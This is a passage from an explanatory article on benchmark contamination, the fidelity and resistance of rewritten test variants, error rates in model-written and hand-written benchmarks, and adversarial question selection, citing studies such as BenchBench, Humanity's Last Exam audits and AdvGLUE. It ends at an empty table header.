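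The drop with reasoning suggests that a model can avoid repeating a memorised answer if it can reason first. Liu and colleagues also paraphrased the questions without changing the numbers. With reasoning, all three models solved at least 99% of these paraphrases in English, which the team took as evidence against memorisation. That inference is weaker, because a model can also recognise a reworded question.

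*RustMizan* (2026) reports a similar contrast in code. It trained three models on a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Rust programs, then used automatic tools to alter the programs. One family of alterations cut the contaminated models' score for picking out vulnerable lines by up to 71.2 points, while another, made up of changes specific to Rust, left the scores strongly inflated. Both families were applied to the same leaked programs, so we can't tell from a label like "mutated" or "rewritten" whether the leak still inflates scores.

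### Matching results question by question

Sun and colleagues dealt with the missing clean copy by making their own pairs. They took models that appeared to be clean, tested them, trained them on the benchmark and tested them again. They also compared results on individual questions as well as average scores. Write each result as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let H be the share of questions on which two lists of results differ. Their two measures are:

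Fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on originals, clean model on variants)

Resistance = 1 − H(clean model on variants, contaminated model on variants)

Here is a test with five questions.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Clean model, variants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, variants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

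Although the clean model scores 60% on both versions, its results differ on questions 3 and 4, so H is 2/5 and fidelity is 0.6. Training on the originals changes the result for question 4 only, so H is 1/5 and resistance is 0.8.

A test needs both fidelity and resistance. An unmodified test has a fidelity of 1 but may have poor resistance. Replacing an arithmetic test with a history test makes resistance high, since training on the arithmetic questions probably won't help, but the new test no longer measures arithmetic.

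Averages can hide large errors in practice too. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, studied methods that leave the questions unchanged and try to suppress memorised answers while the model generates its response. One method brought a contaminated model's average on GSM8K to within 2.1 points of the clean model's. But the contaminated model still did too well on some questions, which added 10.4 points to its average, and the method made it do too badly on others, which subtracted 8.4.

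Counting matches has its own weakness, because a model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Hou and colleagues ran the same clean model twice on GSM8K, with one randomly sampled answer per question, and the result differed on 19% of the questions. A rewrite that changed nothing would therefore have had a fidelity of 0.81. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one half when *p* is one half. With 50 answers per question, the two runs' success rates differed by only 4.1 points on average. Sun and colleagues avoided this sampling noise on multiple-choice questions by taking the option the model gave the highest probability.

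Some matches also happen by chance. A model that scores 70% on each of two unrelated tests will get the same result on an average of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of randomly paired questions, and one that scores 80% on both will match on 68%. A fidelity of 0.65 is therefore much worse than it looks, because it falls between these two chance levels.

### Twenty ways to rewrite a test

Sun and colleagues started with 14 open-weight models and ran three checks for contamination. In one check, they hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in, which is hard to do without having seen the question. Qwen2.5-3B did this far too well on school science questions, so they excluded it. Ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters passed all three checks, though such checks can miss contamination.

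The team tested the models on GSM8K and four other benchmarks. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and MMLU, from which the team used 1,000 questions, covers academic and professional subjects. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. RepliQA contains questions about invented people and places, and was so new that no model could have been trained on it.

The team then contaminated every model with every benchmark in two ways. To imitate a careless developer, they mixed three copies of the test into 20,000 other training examples and trained the model once on the mixture (mild contamination). To imitate a cheating developer, they trained the model three times on the test alone (intensive contamination). The effect varied widely. Mild contamination with GSM8K raised Falcon3-10B's score by 0.8 points, while intensive contamination with RepliQA raised Yi-1.5-34B's by 92.9.

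GPT-4o did all the rewriting, so the experiment compares automatic methods with each other, not with rewriting by people. Sixteen methods were meant to keep the meaning. The lightest add typos or a stray web link, and others swap in synonyms, change the sentence structure or translate the question. The heaviest, called MPA, adds a background scenario, rewords the question and the options, adds another wrong option and shuffles the order. The other four methods change the meaning. One of them turns a question about the Sun's effect on the oceans into one about the Moon and the tides, which is closer to a new question than to a variant.

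The table gives a selection of the results, averaged over the ten models. Each resistance cell shows mild contamination first and intensive contamination second.

| Method | ARC fidelity | ARC resistance | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.923 / 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.882 / 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 | 0.924 / 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.888 / 0.859 |
| MPA | 0.719 | 0.921 / 0.912 | 0.686 | 0.901 / 0.889 |
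| New concept, same style | 0.763 | 0.951 / 0.941 | 0.696 | 0.912 / 0.893 |
| New question testing recall | 0.766 | 0.979 / 0.976 | 0.655 | 0.971 / 0.965 |
| New question testing application | 0.728 | 0.951 / 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.942 / 0.930 |
| New question testing analysis | 0.763 | 0.976 / 0.974 | 0.666 | 0.970 / 0.964 |

Replacing words with synonyms did not help. On TruthfulQA under intensive contamination, resistance was 0.687 with the original wording and 0.680 with synonyms. MPA raised it to 0.725, but training on the original questions still changed more than a quarter of the results.

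No method that preserved the questions' meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unmodified test on all five benchmarks. The methods that rewrote more heavily were significantly more resistant on some, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, but the gains were small for the amount of rewriting involved. On MMLU, MPA raised resistance by about two to four points and lowered fidelity by 31.

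The effect of memory is clearest on RepliQA, because nobody can work out a fact about an invented person. Under intensive contamination, resistance was 0.597 with unchanged questions and 0.598 with an added web link. It rose to 0.688 with synonyms, 0.803 with MPA and 0.959 when the questions were translated into Chinese. The models had memorised the answers in English and mostly couldn't use them in Chinese. But on MMLU, translation into Chinese made almost no difference, with resistance at 0.855 compared with 0.852 for unchanged questions.

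Fidelity on RepliQA was above 0.95 for every method, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that fails nearly everything gets nearly the same results on any two versions of a test. Contamination raised Yi-1.5-34B's score by 92.9 points, so it can't have answered more than 7.1% of the questions correctly beforehand.

Hou and colleagues did the reverse, training on paraphrases and testing on the originals. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, the chance of solving a question changed by an average of 25 percentage points after training on paraphrases and 33 after training on the originals. These averages give equal weight to each level of difficulty. Only half the questions had leaked, and some of the change will be a side effect of further training. Still, the paraphrases had most of the effect of the originals, which supports counting reworded leaks as contamination.

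Memorisation doesn't fully explain a resistance below 1 either. On the untouched GSM8K, mild contamination changed 25.2% of the results but raised the ten models' scores by an average of only 11.5 points, so about 18% of the results went from wrong to right and about 7% went from right to wrong. Memorising the answers wouldn't make a model fail questions that it used to solve, so some of the changes must have occurred because training disturbed the models, and rewriting the questions can't remove those changes.

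The four methods that changed the meaning were significantly more resistant than the untouched test on ARC and MMLU, the two benchmarks on which Sun and colleagues tried them. Questions testing recall or analysis had the highest resistance, at 0.96 to 0.98. (Sun and colleagues name application questions instead of analysis questions in their text, but their table gives application questions 0.93 to 0.95.) Their published abstract says that such methods "sacrifice fidelity for resistance", and fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. For a model that scores between 70% and 80%, unrelated questions would give about the same fidelity as these methods had on MMLU.

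### Should a harder variant have high fidelity?

Fidelity can fall for good or bad reasons. One TruthfulQA question asks "At what age can you vote?" MPA added a passage about democratic principles and, in doing so, restricted the question to the United States. The original answer, that voting ages differ between countries, was no longer correct but stayed in the answer key.

In another case, the original MMLU question was about whether two actions were clearly wrong. GPT-4o replaced it with one about the definition of "moral wrong" in contemporary ethics. A human expert chose a different answer from GPT-4o's. Since philosophers have not agreed on a definition, the new question probably has no right answer.

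A third rewrite has no obvious mistake. The original asks what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce when they react, and the variant asks how those products compare with the products of other acid-base reactions. The variant is harder, so a clean model that knew the original answer may well get it wrong. Fidelity does not distinguish this added difficulty from a broken answer key.

High fidelity is the wrong aim for a variant that is supposed to be harder. A model's results on the originals and the variants must differ on at least as large a share of questions as the gap between its two scores. In MATH-Perturb, GPT-4o scored 67.0% on the originals and 39.4% on the hard variants, so its fidelity could not exceed 0.724 even if it were uncontaminated. That is about the level of MPA on ARC, even though the drop in score was intended.

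Shortcuts raise the same difficulty. If a clean model used a shortcut to get an original question right and fails the variant because the shortcut is gone, the variant has worked as intended, but its fidelity falls. Sun and colleagues accept that low fidelity doesn't necessarily mean the questions are poor. They treat it as a sign that people should inspect the variants, which is reasonable, but inspection removes much of the saving from automation.

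Fidelity suits variants meant to replace a leaked test and produce comparable scores. Resistance is more useful for harder variants because it compares two copies of a model on the same questions, so the added difficulty affects both. But if every answer in the key is wrong, both copies fail every question and resistance is a perfect 1. Somebody therefore also has to check the answers and confirm that a competent solver can reach them.

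### New questions that could pass for old ones

Evaluators can try to write new questions that could have been in the original test and see whether GPT-4 does worse on them, since they can't make a copy of the model that hasn't seen the test. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call such a set a retro-holdout and made one for part of TruthfulQA's section on popular misconceptions. For each new question, they drew an old one at random and matched its topic and sentence structure without copying it.

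The new questions had to pass four tests:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release had to find both sets equally difficult. Their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points.
- A language model trained to tell the two sets apart had to do no better than guessing. It was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- People had to be unable to pick out the new question from a group of three. In 230 attempts they succeeded 31.3% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%.
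- The questions within each set had to resemble one another to a similar degree, according to a program that compares meanings.

The team then tested 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Memorised answers are not the only cause, since a developer who keeps choosing whichever version of a model does best on TruthfulQA will also inflate the score.

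The test of difficulty is the weak point. For two of the three old models, the margin of error was 7 to 8 points, about the size of Mistral 7B's gap. Old models' scores are also a poor measure of how hard questions meant for newer models are. Haimes and colleagues compare an old model to a primary-school child who takes two mathematics exams, one covering all the school years and the other mixing easier school topics with university mathematics. The child may get the same mark on both, although the exams are very different.

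Their standard is still strict. When they applied it to 50 published questions from GSM1k, a newer set modelled on GSM8K, a language model could tell these from GSM8K questions slightly better than chance.

Haimes and colleagues used no language models to write their questions, to keep out any model bias, so they have no generated set to compare with the hand-written one. Some of them had tried such a comparison at a hackathon a year earlier. In *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues (2023) wrote 24 questions by hand and had GPT-4 generate 99. They dropped 27 of the generated questions so that the old model davinci-002 would score the same on the rest as on TruthfulQA. The scores are in per cent.

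| Model | TruthfulQA misconceptions | Hand-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64 | 63 | 88 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86 | 68 | 92 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 93 | 75 | 93 |

The later GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA appears inflated by 18 points when measured against the hand-written questions, but not at all when measured against the generated ones. The generated set looks unreliable, because GPT-3.5 scored 24 points higher on it than on TruthfulQA, although the two were equally hard for davinci-002. Matching the difficulty for a weak model did not match it for stronger ones. The generated questions were probably too easy, which would hide any inflation.

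With only 24 hand-written questions, though, 18 points is about four questions, and the team drew no firm conclusion. The result justifies little more than running a larger comparison, with several hundred questions of each kind.

Hidden questions don't address every type of contamination, even when they match the originals. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types and concludes that a private test set addresses one of them.

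### Shortcuts that work on unseen questions

A model can also do suspiciously well without having seen the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked at questions that give two sentences and ask whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They removed all the nouns, which often leaves too little for a person to go on, and measured how much of each model's performance above chance survived:

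share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (score with nouns − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, for example, fell from 90.8% to 73.3% on a benchmark called MNLI. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 40.0/57.5, or 70%.

All the models that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a benchmark written to fool strong models. One explanation is that MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models recognise its questions even with words missing. The other is that MNLI's wording reveals the answers. Its writers often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not" or "never", and those words remain when the nouns are removed.

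OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search for the test sentences in data from an earlier version. For four models, they compared results on questions whose first sentence appeared there with results on the other questions. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, not all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The search would have missed reworded copies, so the result is only moderate evidence against memorisation.

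Their stronger evidence comes from 368 new questions based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. For most of these, two language models that were not among those tested wrote the second sentence, either imitating MNLI or following instructions to avoid its known clues. Volunteers labelled the results without seeing the intended answers, and the team kept only questions whose labels matched those answers. This left 168 questions in the MNLI style, 148 written to avoid the clues and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

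The same pattern appeared again on these questions. None of the eight language models could have seen them, so memory can't explain the results. Without nouns, the models kept 50% to 75% of their performance on the MNLI-style questions and 37% to 57% on those without the clues. When the team kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", the order reversed. The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style questions and 62% to 74% on those without the clues.

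The evidence is limited because most of the questions had a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the two styles differed in length. On MNLI itself, the commercial models didn't show the same clear reliance on these clues, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that those models had memorised the dataset.

Imitation is a concern for anyone generating variants, because language models can copy the original benchmark's clues into new questions. When the two language models followed MNLI's instructions and examples, 39% of the contradictions they wrote contained a negative word. A simple program trained on MNLI and shown only the second sentence of each new question got 65.5% of them right. When the instructions ruled out the known clues, no contradiction contained a negative word and the program's score fell to 41.9%.

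## How often do automatic variants have wrong or missing answers?

In three recent studies, people who checked samples of model-written test questions found serious faults in 0.2%, 3.4% and 7.5% of them. For two of the best-known hand-written benchmarks, the estimated rates are about 7% for the easier one and 18% to 29% for parts of the harder one. The checkers in these studies used different standards. Most of the model-written questions were new questions on a topic rather than altered seed items, so they are only indirect evidence about variants.

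### Four kinds of fault

A rewrite can change a question's meaning while the answer key stays the same. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. The first question originally asked whether a person can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26, and the second asked the same about 24, so the key was "not equivalent". A program changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which made the two equivalent, but it did not update the key. The voting-age question had the same fault once its new wording restricted it to the United States.

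A question can also be ambiguous. Suppose a generator shortens the phone booth question to "A call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes, then 50 cents. How much does a 60-minute call cost?" The answer is still $31 if each further minute costs 50 cents, but it is $6.50 if 50 cents is a flat fee for the rest of the call.

Sometimes information is missing. If the generator replaces "the first 10 minutes" with "the first few minutes", nobody can work out the cost.

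Finally, the generator can write a sound question but give the wrong answer. For instance, it might charge the whole call at the cheaper rate and put 30 dollars in the answer key. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer may be missing from the options.

A wrong answer key is easy to fix once somebody notices it, because the question still has a right answer. An ambiguous question has to be reworded, and so does a question with missing information, unless the evaluator changes its answer to "cannot be determined".

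### What AdvGLUE's filters removed

Wang and colleagues built the AdvGLUE benchmark by running automatic attacks on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging film reviews and comparing pairs of sentences. The attack programs, including the synonym-swapper TextFooler, searched for changes that fooled BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models voting together. For most of the programs, filtering then removed over 85% of the successful attacks. The published abstract attributes a loss of around 90% to changed meanings and misled annotators, but most of the examples were removed before anyone read them.

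An example first had to fool the other two targets. A program then discarded it if more than 15% of its words had changed. Five people labelled each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four of them agreed and their answer matched the original key. The table gives averages for the five programs that alter individual words, as percentages of their successful attacks.

| Task | Didn't fool the other targets | Changed too many words | Reached people | Rejected by people | Kept |
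|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.5 | 16.0 | 22.5 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| The same, from news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 63.6 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 50.7 | 34.0 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 5.0 |

Human reviewers rejected 10% to 14% of the successful attacks, which is 53% to 71% of the ones they saw. Neither range shows how many of the successful attacks were invalid. Nobody read the examples that earlier filters removed. Some of these were surely faulty, but an example may be valid even if it fools one model but not another, or has a fifth of its words changed. The examples the reviewers saw had fooled all three target models, and choosing examples that models get wrong also favors those with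 wrong answer keys.

People also disagreed with some of the official labels on unaltered examples. Their majority vote matched the label for 95% of film reviews but only 85% of MNLI's sentence pairs, so they would have rejected some examples even without the programs' changes.

Programs with similar overall losses can differ greatly in how many of their examples people reject. On film reviews, TextFooler, which swaps in near-synonyms, lost 90.6% of its successful attacks, and TextBugger, which inserts typos, lost 90.0%. But people rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw and only 22% of the TextBugger ones, because a near-synonym often changes the meaning of a review and a typo rarely does.

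The human check wasn't perfect either, since Wang and colleagues print the MMA question as an example from the finished benchmark. They also added hand-written examples without applying the same filters, so we can't tell from AdvGLUE whether people would have done better.

### BenchBench

Language models now write far better English than those programs did. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often these models write usable questions. They gave each model a summary of an existing test's topics and terms, with snippets of sample questions, and asked for new questions with answers. About a quarter of the questions were meant to be adversarial, defined here as harder or built around an edge case.

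Six generators wrote questions for all nine test settings: computer science and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know or believe), each in English and Chinese; medicine in three formats; and mathematics in two. Two more, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, wrote questions for the English computer science test only.

Programs rejected questions with formatting errors, and a panel of ten or twelve models answered the rest. Another model checked for ambiguous or ill-posed questions and wrong answer keys. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 (89%) were accepted.

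The table compares the six shared generators. Discrimination is the correlation, across the models in the panel, between getting a question right and doing well on the other questions. It is negative if weaker models did better on the question than stronger ones.

| Generator | Rejected | Average discrimination | Questions with negative discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
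| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

Rejection rates varied as much with the kind of question as with the generator. Based on the published totals, the filters rejected 8% of ordinary questions and 19% of adversarial ones. They rejected 4% of the questions that the generators had labelled easiest and 20% of those labelled hardest. They also rejected 6% of multiple-choice questions with a single right answer, compared with 24% of questions that required a structured answer, such as a numbered list.

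Some of the rejected questions were probably sound. The filters also removed questions that couldn't be marked reliably, and the quality judge may have mistaken hard questions for broken ones. It was given the answer key alongside a few models' answers. If those models all get a hard question wrong, their answers disagree with the key, much as they would if the key were wrong. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias with Qwen-Plus as the judge. It gave harder MATH questions lower marks for soundness, although the team treated every question as sound.

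Two people also reviewed a sample of 150 BenchBench questions, 25 from each shared generator, and both gave a verdict on 146 of them. At least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in 5 of those 146 questions, or 3.4%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%.

The two raters agreed on 97.3% of the questions. But their agreement after correction for chance, measured by a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both figures can be right because flaws were rare. The raters disagreed on 4 questions, so they must have agreed on only one of the 5 flawed ones. Between them they gave 6 "fatal flaw" verdicts out of 292. If those verdicts had fallen at random, the raters would have disagreed on 4.04% of the questions, and they actually disagreed on 2.74%:

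alpha = 1 − 2.74/4.04 = 0.32

The high raw agreement therefore comes mostly from questions that both raters passed. The audit is decent evidence that fatal flaws were uncommon, but it doesn't reliably identify which questions had them. If we count only the flaw that both raters saw, the rate drops to 0.7%.

### When a test looks hard because it is broken

The BenchBench generators with more rejected questions also tended to write less discriminating ones, even among the questions that were kept (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues suggest that many tests look hard because their questions are ambiguous or invalid. That is plausible, but a correlation across six generators is weak evidence. A correlation this strong would occur by chance nearly one time in five, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

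Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct experiment. They had GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice mathematics questions, at first with no checks on the answers. They then made it check each step as it wrote and answer its own question several times. If its most common answer differed from the key, it compared the two lines of reasoning and chose between them. With these checks, a model judge's score for soundness rose from 0.62 to 1.02, on a scale where the hand-written MATH benchmark scores 1. The test-taking models' error rate on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 63% to 52%. Part of this drop probably came from correcting keys that had marked right answers wrong, though the checks may also have led the generator to write easier questions.

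Broken questions can also hide real differences between models. If two models fail every broken question and a fifth of the test is broken, a true gap of 10 points between them appears as 8. Evaluators will therefore usually need a longer test to detect the same difference. Yuan and colleagues calculate that broken questions don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking as long as both models do equally well on them, but their formula starts from the observed gap, which the broken questions have already shrunk.

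A low score is a reason to read the questions that most models got wrong before calling the test difficult.

### Errors in model-written and hand-written tests

Yuan and colleagues manually checked 80 questions from their finished generator. Three had the wrong answer key and three had no correct option, an overall error rate of 7.5%, with a margin of error from about 3.5% to 15%.

The lowest rate comes from *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities. Language models wrote and verified its questions, and one of the benchmark's authors then checked 420 of them and found one wrong label (0.24%). Another 40 disagreements came from errors in extracting models' responses, which can also distort scores but aren't faults in the questions. The rate may be too low because an author was checking their own benchmark.

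MedCalc, a test of medical calculations whose creators used a language model to help produce the answers, is at the other extreme. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit in which five copies of an AI agent reviewed each of the 1,047 test questions. At least four of the five flagged the answers to 279 questions (26.6%) as suspicious. Some of these questions were impossible to answer. Physicians reviewed seven of the suspected errors and agreed with the agents every time. Seven is a small sample, but if only 60% of the suspicions had been right, the chance of physicians confirming all seven would have been about 3%.

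For comparison, *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the documented error rate of MMLU, a hand-written benchmark, at about 6.7%, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. The rate varies with the sample. Experts had found faults in only 9 (2.4%) of the 373 expert-reviewed MMLU questions used in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026).

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, with a prize fund of $500,000. Questions went to human review only if leading models failed them. Of more than 70,000 logged submission attempts, about 13,000 reached that review.

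This filter concentrates wrong answer keys in hand-written questions as it does in automatic ones. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models failed all of them, about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong keys. The reviewers were supposed to catch these, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

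FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a LessWrong post, reports that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. An update to the post adds that the exam's own team also checked and estimated an error rate of 18%. Counting experts' disagreements differently raises the team's figure for a health-focused subset from 18% to 25%.

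In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They passed 668 questions as published, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Many revisions only corrected the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so the 73% of questions that were revised or unsettled aren't all faulty.

Their results allow a better estimate. On text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. Across all text-only questions, it rose by 10.0 points. If the rise came only from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the total (10.0/38.0). The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%. Some changes only repaired formatting, so the share with real errors may be lower, but the unsettled questions probably contain errors too.

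One of the revised chemistry questions used incorrect molecular masses, so its numbers contradicted one another and it had no solution. Another question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer key was "less than 1", because of small numerical differences in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

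The large gains in score partly reflect Zhai and colleagues' method. They used models' answers to help find suspect questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answer keys may match models' answers more often than they should. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

The fairest comparison is between MMLU's 6.7% and the 3.4% and 7.5% for model-written questions of ordinary difficulty. Given the margins of error, there's no clear difference between them. The exam's 18% to 29% isn't a fair comparison because its human writers had to write questions that defeated the best models. A proper test would have the same checkers examine hand-written and automatic questions without knowing which were which, and none of these audits did that.

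Variants can also inherit errors from hand-written seed items. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced errors in later benchmarks to the datasets that their creators had copied from. If 7% of the seed items have wrong keys, a rewriter who preserves each item's meaning and key will also preserve those errors. Evaluators should therefore check the seed items before making thousands of variants.

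### Which checks catch faulty answers?

**Running a reference solution.** A separate program or formal solver is the most reliable check when code can express the whole question, as with arithmetic, logic puzzles and short programs. It fails if whoever translated the question into code misread it. Some of MedCalc's wrong answers came from taking the wrong details from the case and others from combining them incorrectly, and exact arithmetic can't fix either mistake. A solver also can't detect a second reasonable meaning in the wording, because the code contains only one. Many questions can't be expressed in code. BenchBench used exact marking wherever possible, but a model still had to grade about 22% of the answers.

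A second model can check questions on any subject, and one from another provider is less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes, but the results are mixed. Yuan and colleagues compared a model judge with their own check of 80 questions, which found 6 faulty. The judge flagged 5 questions, including only 3 of the 6. Discarding those 5 would have lowered the error rate from 7.5% to 4%, but would also have removed two questions that people considered sound.

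Requiring more models to agree on each error reduces false alarms but misses more real errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in the test labels. Models from at least two of the three providers agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. Choosing the better reply is partly a matter of taste, so models would probably agree more often about mathematics.

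Having several people answer each question is the best check for ambiguity, and the most expensive. If competent people answer without seeing the key and disagree, the wording is probably at fault. The check depends on their competence. Crowd workers can judge a film review but not a question about virology, and experts in a hurry can miss errors in their own field. People can also misread a question in the same way, which may be how the MMA question got past five annotators. Some disagreement will remain even on a clean test. Five raters labelled 600 of MIRROR's items and agreed unanimously on 85.5% of them.

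If strong models fail a question that weaker ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. Land turned this into a statistical test and applied it to seven benchmarks, using results from 114 models. Of the questions the test flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Because the method needs results from many models, it suits published benchmarks better than new variants.

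Other statistical signals find a smaller share of the faulty questions. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, the best combination of signals flagged 11 of the 373 MMLU questions, and 4 of those were faulty. That is about 15 times the success rate of picking questions at random, but the combination missed 5 of the 9 known faults. Reviewers can use such signals to decide which questions to read first, but can't assume the remaining questions are sound.

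## Are automatic variants plausible, and does implausibility change the score?

The river puzzle in which a forklift eats a payroll report is valid but implausible. A model that solves the wolf, goat and cabbage version but gets this one wrong may have memorised the original. Or it may have lost track of rules that contradict ordinary facts about forklifts, or treated "eats" as a typing error and solved a different problem.

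A plausible variant with the same logic helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose a cleaner has to take drums of bleach, ammonia and vinegar across a yard, one at a time. A safety rule forbids leaving the bleach unattended beside either of the others, because both mixtures give off toxic gas. The bleach replaces the goat, and the answer is still seven trips, counting returns. If the model also fails the bleach version, it probably depended on the wolf story. If it fails only the forklift version, the odd story is the more likely cause, and the failure is weak evidence about how the model would handle a realistic request.

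### Collecting whatever defeats a model

Odd questions easily make a model fail, so a generator that keeps only the questions a model fails may drift towards odd ones. Bowman and Dahl (2021) make a more general objection to building tests this way in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They want a test to cover the full range of language and skills that a task involves. Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong stops the test from covering skills that model already has, even if they are essential to the task. Any model that makes mistakes will fail a test made entirely of them, and such a test may not be reasonable.

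The selection can also favor a model because it fails on different questions. Suppose model A gets 10% of questions wrong, model B gets 20% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On the questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although B makes twice as many errors overall.

Bowman and Dahl don't think writing questions by hand solves the problem. Experts tend to write questions about phenomena that researchers already study, and crowd workers tend to write a lot of easy, repetitive ones.

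*Adversarial NLI* (2019) is good evidence that questions written to fool a model can expose more than that model's quirks. For this dataset, people tried to write sentence pairs that a model would misclassify and another person would classify correctly. Training on these pairs produced the best scores of the time on existing tests of the same task. It should not have helped much on those tests if the pairs had exposed only one model's quirks.

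Rare inputs also matter to anyone who needs a reliable system. Suppose one request in a thousand is oddly worded, and a model fails on half of the oddly worded requests but only 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it fails on 500 odd ones and 9,990 ordinary ones, or about 1% overall. A test made only of odd requests would show a 50% failure rate, which is useless as an estimate of the overall rate. But the 500 failures are real, and a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one odd request, too few to reveal the weakness.

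Bowman and Dahl accept part of this. They expect much of the future value of tests to come from rare, difficult cases, because good models get nearly everything else right. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes far more questions. They say it takes a hundred times as many, though the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about twelve times as many. They also think occasional contests could be useful for measuring how hard it is, for each of several models, to find valid questions that the model gets wrong.

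The argument about rare inputs doesn't support the forklift puzzle, which almost never comes up in practice. The puzzle can still be useful for diagnosis, but only alongside a control such as the bleach puzzle.

### Word swaps by people and by programs

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's edits read more naturally than a program's. Both had to make a RoBERTa model misjudge whether a film review was positive or negative, and both could change the review only by replacing individual words.

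After some practice tasks, 43 crowd workers edited 170 reviews, with instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw the model's response after each round of changes, and the interface highlighted the words that affected it most. Four programs edited the same reviews: TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms; Genetic, which evolves edits over successive generations; BAE, which uses replacements from BERT; and SememePSO, which substitutes words that share basic units of meaning. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the reviews on scales from 1 to 5.

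| Editor | Reviews that fooled the model | Share of those that kept their sentiment | Average loss of naturalness | Average queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
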